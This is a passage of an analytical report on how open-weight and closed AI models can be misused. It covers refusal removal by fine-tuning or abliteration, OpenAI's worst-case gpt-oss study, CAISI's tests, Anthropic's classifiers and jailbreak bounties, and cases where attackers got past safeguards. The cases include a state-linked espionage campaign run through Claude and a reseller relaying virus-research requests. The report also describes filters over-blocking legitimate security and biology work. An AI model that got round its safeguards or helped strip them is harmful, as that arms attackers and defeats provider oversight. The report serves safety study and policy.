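Sometimes neither removing refusals nor training for skill changes much, because the released model already complies and has most of the skill that training could give it. For example, a released model that complies with 95% of harmful requests and succeeds at 40% of those completes 38% overall. If someone removes the remaining refusals and trains the model to succeed 42% of the time, the overall rate rises only to 42%. GLM-5.2, which did not refuse exploit tasks as released, may be close to this case for cyberattacks.

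The formula treats each request as a single attempt, but people can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who tried the closed model 20 times would have a 46% chance of getting at least one usable answer, about the same as one attempt with the fully modified open model. But attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. A provider may notice the repeated attempts and close the account, whereas no provider monitors someone who runs the open model at home.

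A gain in skill that looks trivial on a test of single questions could also nearly double the success rate of a long cyberattack. An attack may take 20 steps, each of which has to work. With a 90% chance of success at each step, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time, and with a 93% chance it succeeds 23% of the time. The gain would matter less if the attacker could spot failed steps and repeat them.

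The formula also doesn't account for the user's expertise. A novice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake, while an expert can correct the mistake but may not have needed the model. Causing actual harm with a usable answer also takes further steps, particularly in biology, where someone has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

### How much refusal removal adds

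Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, measured how removing refusals affects two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They use "safety gap" to mean the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

Measuring that capability directly would require a set of realistic harmful requests with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues instead measured the two factors separately. To measure willingness, they gave each model 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used another AI model to judge whether it complied. To measure knowledge, they used a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless questions on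 related subjects. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not affect the score.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, but with their safeguards removed they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their accuracy on the test of biology knowledge, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

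The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the original Llama models. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied much more often than the others as released. At 95% compliance, the product would be about 0.52 with the smallest model's accuracy and 0.81 with the largest model's. The safety gap therefore widens with size, because larger models answer more accurately once they stop refusing. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

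A developer that tested only the released versions would see almost no increase in risk from the smallest model to the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with safeguards removed. At least in mid-2025, developers using the usual safety test for open models could miss most of the increase in risk as models get larger.

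Removing a model's refusals does not have to make it worse at other things. When Dombrowski and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove refusals, ratings of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The method behind "abliterated" models left the quality of answers almost unchanged, and it needs less computing because it involves no training.

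The trend is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Each question in the knowledge test has four possible answers, so a model that guessed would score 25% and could appear fairly dangerous once it stopped refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger because answering harmless questions is easier than giving someone instructions that work. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Still, the gap should widen with size in any family whose larger models know more and whose refusals are equally easy to remove.

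### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do this. They tested Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* bases its argument against restricting open weights partly on these experiments.

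This is probably because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals. If a hospital trains a model on thousands of medical notes, none of them shows the model refusing a request, so nothing in the training preserves that behaviour. The hospital may not notice the change, because its staff never make the requests that the model used to refuse.

Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 and on 1,000 harmless examples to represent someone who adapts a model for a legitimate purpose and then publishes it or offers it through an API, where a malicious user can reach it. If the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, that user would benefit without having modified anything. Counts of models whose safeguards people deliberately weakened therefore miss cases like this one.

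*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on attacks and defences, describes models that became less safe in general after being fine-tuned on a narrow subject or to act as agents. Safety results for an original model therefore may not apply to a fine-tuned version, and whoever did the fine-tuning needs to test the new version.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

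None of these experiments tried to make a model better at a harmful task. OpenAI's researchers tried this before the company released gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results. OpenAI published the paper on 5 August 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot develop a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

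Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests held up. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

The researchers trained the biology version to use a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. They also trained it on public and in-house biology questions, and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where the model had trailed human experts the most. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests.

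o3 was the comparison model because OpenAI had already judged it below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the trained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it was also below High.

The table gives the scores, in percent, from three of the four biology tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The first test consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the second, the model must find errors in published laboratory protocols. The third is similar but uses protocols that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

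| Model | Biological threat questions | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
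| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human expert baseline | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the threat questions because it refused to answer them. Removing refusals alone raised its score to 62.5, while browsing and biology training together added 9 points. Removing refusals could not help much on the two protocol tests, because their questions are harmless and should not trigger refusals. After all the training, the model scored only 1.7 points higher than the released version on published protocols and 2.7 points higher on unpublished ones. These gains are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

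All the models did better than experts at writing about biological threats but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. A novice in a laboratory would mostly need help with troubleshooting, so the results are reassuring on balance. But the protocol troubleshooting tests are also done on paper, so they can only approximate what happens when someone follows a model's advice in a laboratory.

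The trained model stayed below o3 on all three tests in the table. On the fourth, a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, it scored one point higher than o3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also reports four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, in which the trained model did about as well as o3 on average. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio's full assessment, which included manual testing, found the model less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough. Overall, the evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that the model stayed below o3, though in some areas the margin was small or absent.

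gpt-oss added a little biological capability beyond what other open models already had. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The maliciously fine-tuned version had a clear lead only on the unpublished protocols. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

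OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before pre-training gpt-oss. To look for an effect, the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After both were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they scored about the same on biology. Training gpt-oss on the missing data may therefore give an attacker little benefit, though the researchers concede that further pre-training might have raised the scores.

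### Why cyber training added so little

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text. For the final test, they reserved a set of professional-level challenges and added five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

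The training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained version finished 3 percentage points below o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack in the simulated networks without hints. The other training methods tested, and the ways of choosing among several attempts, each added no more than four points.

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, did not help in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss had never refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly, making mistakes with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. It had already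 had a lot of training in these general skills, so the researchers were not surprised that training on 264 puzzles made little difference.

Repeated attempts would have helped more. The researchers estimated from the rate at which extra attempts improved the scores that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on someone else's network probably could not, since each failure might alert the defenders.

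The researchers expected these tests to understate, in some respects, what an attacker could achieve. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the software connecting the model to its tools was basic. They still judged the added risk to be small, which helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. The conference version concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

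### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and considers 5 of its 6 urgent ones implemented. In response to some of the recommendations, OpenAI corrected a version of the published-protocols test that had overstated models' abilities, and it added the training on protocol errors to the biology data. Without that training, a low score on the protocol tests might only have shown that OpenAI had not tried hard enough to raise it.

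METR considers the sixth urgent recommendation, to publish clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but shared neither the thresholds nor its reasons for them. This leaves a real gap in the argument, because outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 but not how far either model was from the High threshold. By METR's account, o3 was close to High and had beaten the expert baselines in three of the four older biology tests. The published-protocols test was the only exception, so the argument may have depended heavily on it.

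The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the final version, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

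METR also describes a case that the study left out. A biology start-up with a larger budget than OpenAI assumed could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Someone else could then misuse that model without paying for the training. OpenAI's estimate of what a single well-funded attacker could do doesn't cover what many people could do by building on one another's work.

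### How far the result applies in late 2026

OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* applies the earlier worst-case estimate for gpt-oss to the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI made these models by fine-tuning gpt-oss without any new biology or cybersecurity data. The reasoning is sound for a closely related model with similar skills, but it does not extend to a stronger model from another developer.

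Open models have improved much since then. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models in 2026 were about four months behind the frontier. Closed models had passed o3 long before then, so the best open ones had almost certainly passed it too. The cyber result is the most out of date. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's tests could complete a simulated attack unaided, but a year later Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3 strong at building working exploits. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is therefore no evidence that a leading open model of late 2026 would stay below High.

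OpenAI's researchers anticipated this. They warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace.

The finding that skill training added little may hold up better, because developers now put even more effort into training models to use tools and finish long tasks, which leaves an attacker less to improve. But training could also add more to newer models. The gpt-oss cyber version failed mainly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. A newer model without those weaknesses might be limited instead by a lack of specialised knowledge, which an attacker could supply through training. Small improvements at each step of a long attack could also matter more than they did in 2025, when no model reached the end.

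There is some evidence for a larger skill effect. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that further training made several open language models better at harmful tasks as well as more willing to attempt them. A worst-case estimate for GLM-5.3 or its successors therefore requires testing fine-tuned versions, and few developers have promised to do so. Only OpenAI has committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, according to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, and there is little evidence of how far it has kept that commitment.

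### Models that lack the skill until someone adds it

Large language models are trained on so much text that they contain some knowledge of almost every subject before anyone fine-tunes them. More specialised models may lack a dangerous skill altogether, in which case fine-tuning matters much more.

Biological design models are one example. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new sequences. Evo 2, one of the best known, has open weights. A model that continues a DNA sequence has no way to refuse a request, so the main built-in safeguard is to leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training. In the formula, the chance of complying is already close to 1, and the developer tries to keep the chance of success low.

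*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that common techniques, including fine-tuning, could recover knowledge that data filtering was meant to keep out of these models. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy worked on the paper with the company Scale, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety.

They also suggest that the model may have retained some of the harmful knowledge despite the filtering. If so, fine-tuning partly brings out what the model had already learned from related organisms, and an attacker may need less new data than the developer had hoped. Testing the model as released would miss this, much as testing a chatbot with its refusals on misses what it could otherwise answer. The danger is still limited, because better predictions about a virus do not give the user the laboratory skills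 to produce one.

Image models fine-tuned on one person's likeness are perhaps the clearest case of added skill. An image generator has usually not learned what a private individual looks like, so it cannot produce a recognisable picture of that person from a name alone. Fine-tuning on photographs of the person teaches it their appearance. Some people use their own photographs to make portraits, but others use the technique to make sexual images of someone without consent, and such models circulate widely.

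Before release, a developer can test whether an image model produces sexual images at all and how easily a user can teach it a new face. The developer can't directly test whether the model can make sexual images of a particular victim, because the user chooses the victim later. Fine-tuning may become less important here as more image models accept a photograph as part of the request, because a model that can copy a face from one picture needs no further training to depict a private individual. The outcome then depends on whether the model refuses the request.

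## What provider controls stop, and what they block by mistake

A closed model may be safer than a less capable open one only because of its safeguards, so its safety depends on how much misuse the provider's filters, monitoring and bans catch. Filters that stop attackers also block some defenders.

### CAISI's comparison of closed models with GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) comes closest to a like-for-like test of guarded closed models and an unguarded open one. CAISI tested each model in the form an ordinary user would get. It used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through cloud services, with the providers' filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filter, as a self-hosting user would.

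One test consisted of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, on subjects such as sabotage and getting past security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. A second test used sensitive biology questions, which CAISI keeps private. GLM-5.2 answered these more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI graded whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

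The third test gave models 10 tasks that each required building a working exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Nothing in the tasks suggested a criminal purpose. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model sent before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its refusal training therefore responds mostly to requests that state a malicious purpose, and a competent attacker has no reason to state one.

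CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals, and CAISI did not test such altered copies. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. With GLM-5.2, even that jailbreak tended to make the answers to cyber requests less detailed. But a misuser with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, so resistance to jailbreaks matters mainly when someone else hosts the model.

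The test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from provider controls. The American models differ from GLM-5.2 in both their refusal training and their filters, and either could explain why they answered fewer biology questions. A cleaner experiment would send the same harmful requests to one closed model with its filters on and then off. When CAISI measured capability, it ran the American models with their filters off to reduce refusals. That suggests the filters interrupt exploit work, but the assessment doesn't give refusal rates for both settings. It also leaves out monitoring and bans, which act on an account over time.

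With filters off, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% of the available points on the full set of exploit tasks and Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, while GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. An attacker can use GLM-5.2's full capability without bypassing any controls, so the closed models are worth the trouble only if their controls let through enough of their extra capability.

### How classifiers work

Most of the input and output filters that providers use are classifiers, models trained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic begins with a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. It uses other models to generate many examples based on this list, then trains its classifiers on them.

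Separate input and output classifiers can miss an answer that looks harmless by itself but is harmful as a reply to a particular request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. It needed about 50% more computing than the older pair, so they split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a more accurate one that needed more computing. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. The probe adds almost no computing, and the whole system needs less than a fortieth of the computing of the original exchange classifier.

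Anthropic offered testers bounties for getting past each version. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a domain, and try it on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table lists a bypass as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

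| Classifier system | Test requests | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system, before probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate halved after the first system, but with so few bypasses, chance could account for much of the difference. Testers found four bypasses of the first system that drew answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such bypass of the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

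Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. This is strong evidence that an amateur would fail. But a government agency could easily pay for 1,700 hours, which is about ten months of full-time work for one person. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

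Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that evaded the older classifiers on harmless graduate-level science questions. Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A filter can therefore reduce the value of the answers that get through as well as their number. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

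### How often filters block harmless requests

The first published version of these classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of conversations on Anthropic's chatbot and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so that is only about 19 extra refusals. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of real traffic when Anthropic ran it silently in the background.

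Even if the classifier flags only 0.05% of exchanges, most of those it blocks could be harmless, because so few people ask for help with weapons. Suppose that 10 out of a million exchanges are real attempts to get such help, and that the classifier catches 9 of them. It flags 500 exchanges in total, so 491 of those are harmless. Few users would notice, but the mistaken blocks will fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden subjects. A virologist may run into the filter every day.

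Providers can adjust this balance by choosing how high a classifier must score an exchange before the system blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June 2026, the margin was larger than in any earlier launch. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so the user loses some quality but usually still gets help.

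The cyber classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests into four groups. Anthropic wants to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as building exploits or testing a client's network by breaking into it. It also blocks a large share of "low-risk dual use", such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Only the "benign" group, which includes debugging, log analysis and responding to attacks, should normally get through.

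Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, and Anthropic says it will keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. When Fable 5 blocks an authorised tester doing such work, the block doesn't count as a false positive, because the classifier is designed to block it. Published false-positive rates therefore understate how often the controls block legitimate specialists.

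Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors got most of the benefit. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

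Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session. This figure shows improvement but not how many harmless requests the filters still stop, because Anthropic has not given the starting rate. The filters on the new model, Fable 5.1, are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

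One comparison covers ordinary work by the same model under tighter and looser controls. Kelly reports on the website of the software vendor Waxell that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. Mythos 5.1, the identical model with the looser safeguards that vetted users get, scored 60.9%. The five-point loss is noticeable but modest, and a customer could plausibly accept it to get a stronger model, though some may prefer to leave. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

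### Repairing a bypass after release

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The controls came on 12 June, three days after the models' release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

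Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Nobody could have fixed downloaded copies of an open model this way. But the classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and its success against a known technique doesn't show how well it will block the next one.

The bypass was probably not very dangerous. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company now proposes to grade jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to discover. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak becomes less serious as freely available models improve, even if nobody fixes it. By the same logic,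 a provider's filters prevent less harm once an open model can do what they block.

### Monitoring and bans

Filters check one exchange at a time, so providers use monitoring and bans to catch misuse spread over many exchanges. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. In the second half of 2025, it reversed 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. Mistaken bans may have become more common, or the company may have become more willing to admit them.

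The number of bans is a poor measure of how much misuse they prevented. Anthropic bans people for breaking any of its rules, including the rule against using Claude from countries it does not serve, and one operator can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributes the pool to Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic moved to a second one. Individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show where the controls worked or failed.

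### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the human operators chose targets and approved the most important steps.

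Claude's refusal training did not prevent the operation. The operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms, and each task looked like routine testing when seen alone. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and warning victims and the authorities.

The provider's controls limited the damage but did not prevent it, since the attackers had already stolen data when Anthropic detected the campaign. Anthropic gives the date of detection but not the date the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the monitoring took to work. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, no provider would have seen the pattern or been able to warn the victims. Claude's errors also slowed the group, because it exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that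 did not work, but defenders could not count on such errors from a more reliable model.

Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after this case, but later attackers also had time to do harm. The September 2026 report describes data thieves who used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacker in Addis Ababa whom Uren described had also kept going after the models flagged ten of his requests. Flagging a request stops an attacker only if the system blocks the request or someone acts on the flag quickly.

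Apart from one case of copying by a rival developer, Anthropic found none of this misuse on Fable or Mythos-class models. These models' stronger controls may be the reason. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended in August, and only vetted partners could use Mythos. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

### Virus research through a reseller

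The same report contains what Anthropic believes is the first public evidence from a private company that its platform may have been misused for biological weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to alter the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

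The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic's investigators then found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments.

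The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform further through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies. The platform also began using other developers' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

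The filter worked, but the ban lasted only days, and the researchers took their refused requests to other models. Anthropic's controls denied them better help only if those models were worse at virology than Claude. Otherwise, the controls achieved little beyond some delay and a warning to the authorities. Provider controls therefore protect better when all providers of comparable models have them.

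Another of Anthropic's cases supports the more favourable reading. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers guarded the stronger models, the researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's own estimate is that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, which fits what those models can do.

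The classifiers did not block the remaining three cases. In about an hour, a customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep known weapons from novices, not to stop expert research of this kind.

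Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so the cases may not strictly be misuse. But they suggest that Uren's point about hacking, that requests alone don't reveal intent, holds for biology too.

### Fine-tuning services

A provider that lets customers fine-tune a closed model weakens one of its own safeguards. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes experiments by Qi and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. The model then answered a wide range of dangerous requests. The examples did not cover those tasks, so the training had removed the model's refusals rather than taught it new skills.

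Screening the training data did not solve the problem, because the researchers got similar results with 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. Stanford HAI concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones, and advised policymakers to pay less attention to the distinction between the two.

A customer could remove a closed model's refusals by fine-tuning as cheaply as an open model's, but the provider would keep its other controls. Fine-tuning does not change a separate classifier that reads the requests and answers, and filters of this kind have improved a good deal since 2024. The probes in Anthropic's newest system could be more vulnerable on customised models, because they read the main model's internal activity, which fine-tuning alters. The provider would have to check that the probes still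 work on each customised version.

There is much less public evidence about changes to the fine-tuning services themselves. CAISI did not test a customised closed model, and in April 2026 *The Open-Weight Paradox* still relied on the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. Those experiments show what can happen when refusal training is the main defence. They are weak evidence about services that also have good classifiers, but some services may not have them.

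### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because the filters on closed models had blocked the team's analysis of a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the analysis as reconstructing the order of events, listing the stolen passwords and keys, and separating real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face did not name the closed models, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentioned only a model from a leading American company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the filters blocked work that Anthropic meant to allow, because its list of benign uses includes log analysis, incident response and taking malicious software apart to study it. The stricter classifier that came with Fable 5 on 1 July may have made such mistakes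 more likely.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face for much the same reason that CAISI criticised it. A model that never refuses to build an exploit will also help examine one. Neither a laboratory test nor a single incident can show whether this permissiveness does more good than harm, because that depends on who uses the model and how often.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, which were off during the test, would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is plausible, since the models carried out thousands of plainly hostile actions. However, an attack is easier to recognise afterwards than while it is happening, and flagging it does not necessarily stop it in time. The finding also helps explain the trouble Hugging Face had with other companies' filters, because the records of an attack contain the same commands as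 the attack.

Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Many smaller organisations could not follow Hugging Face's advice without help, because they lack both the machines and the staff to run a model of that size.

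### Trusted access

Providers address this problem with trusted access. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, on the same day as Fable 5, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run essential infrastructure. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its strongest cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

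A provider can lift only the safeguards that interfere with a user's work. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists a version of Mythos 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with looser biology filters. If an exemption leaves the cyber safeguards on, a biology account that was stolen or obtained dishonestly would be of limited use to a hacker.

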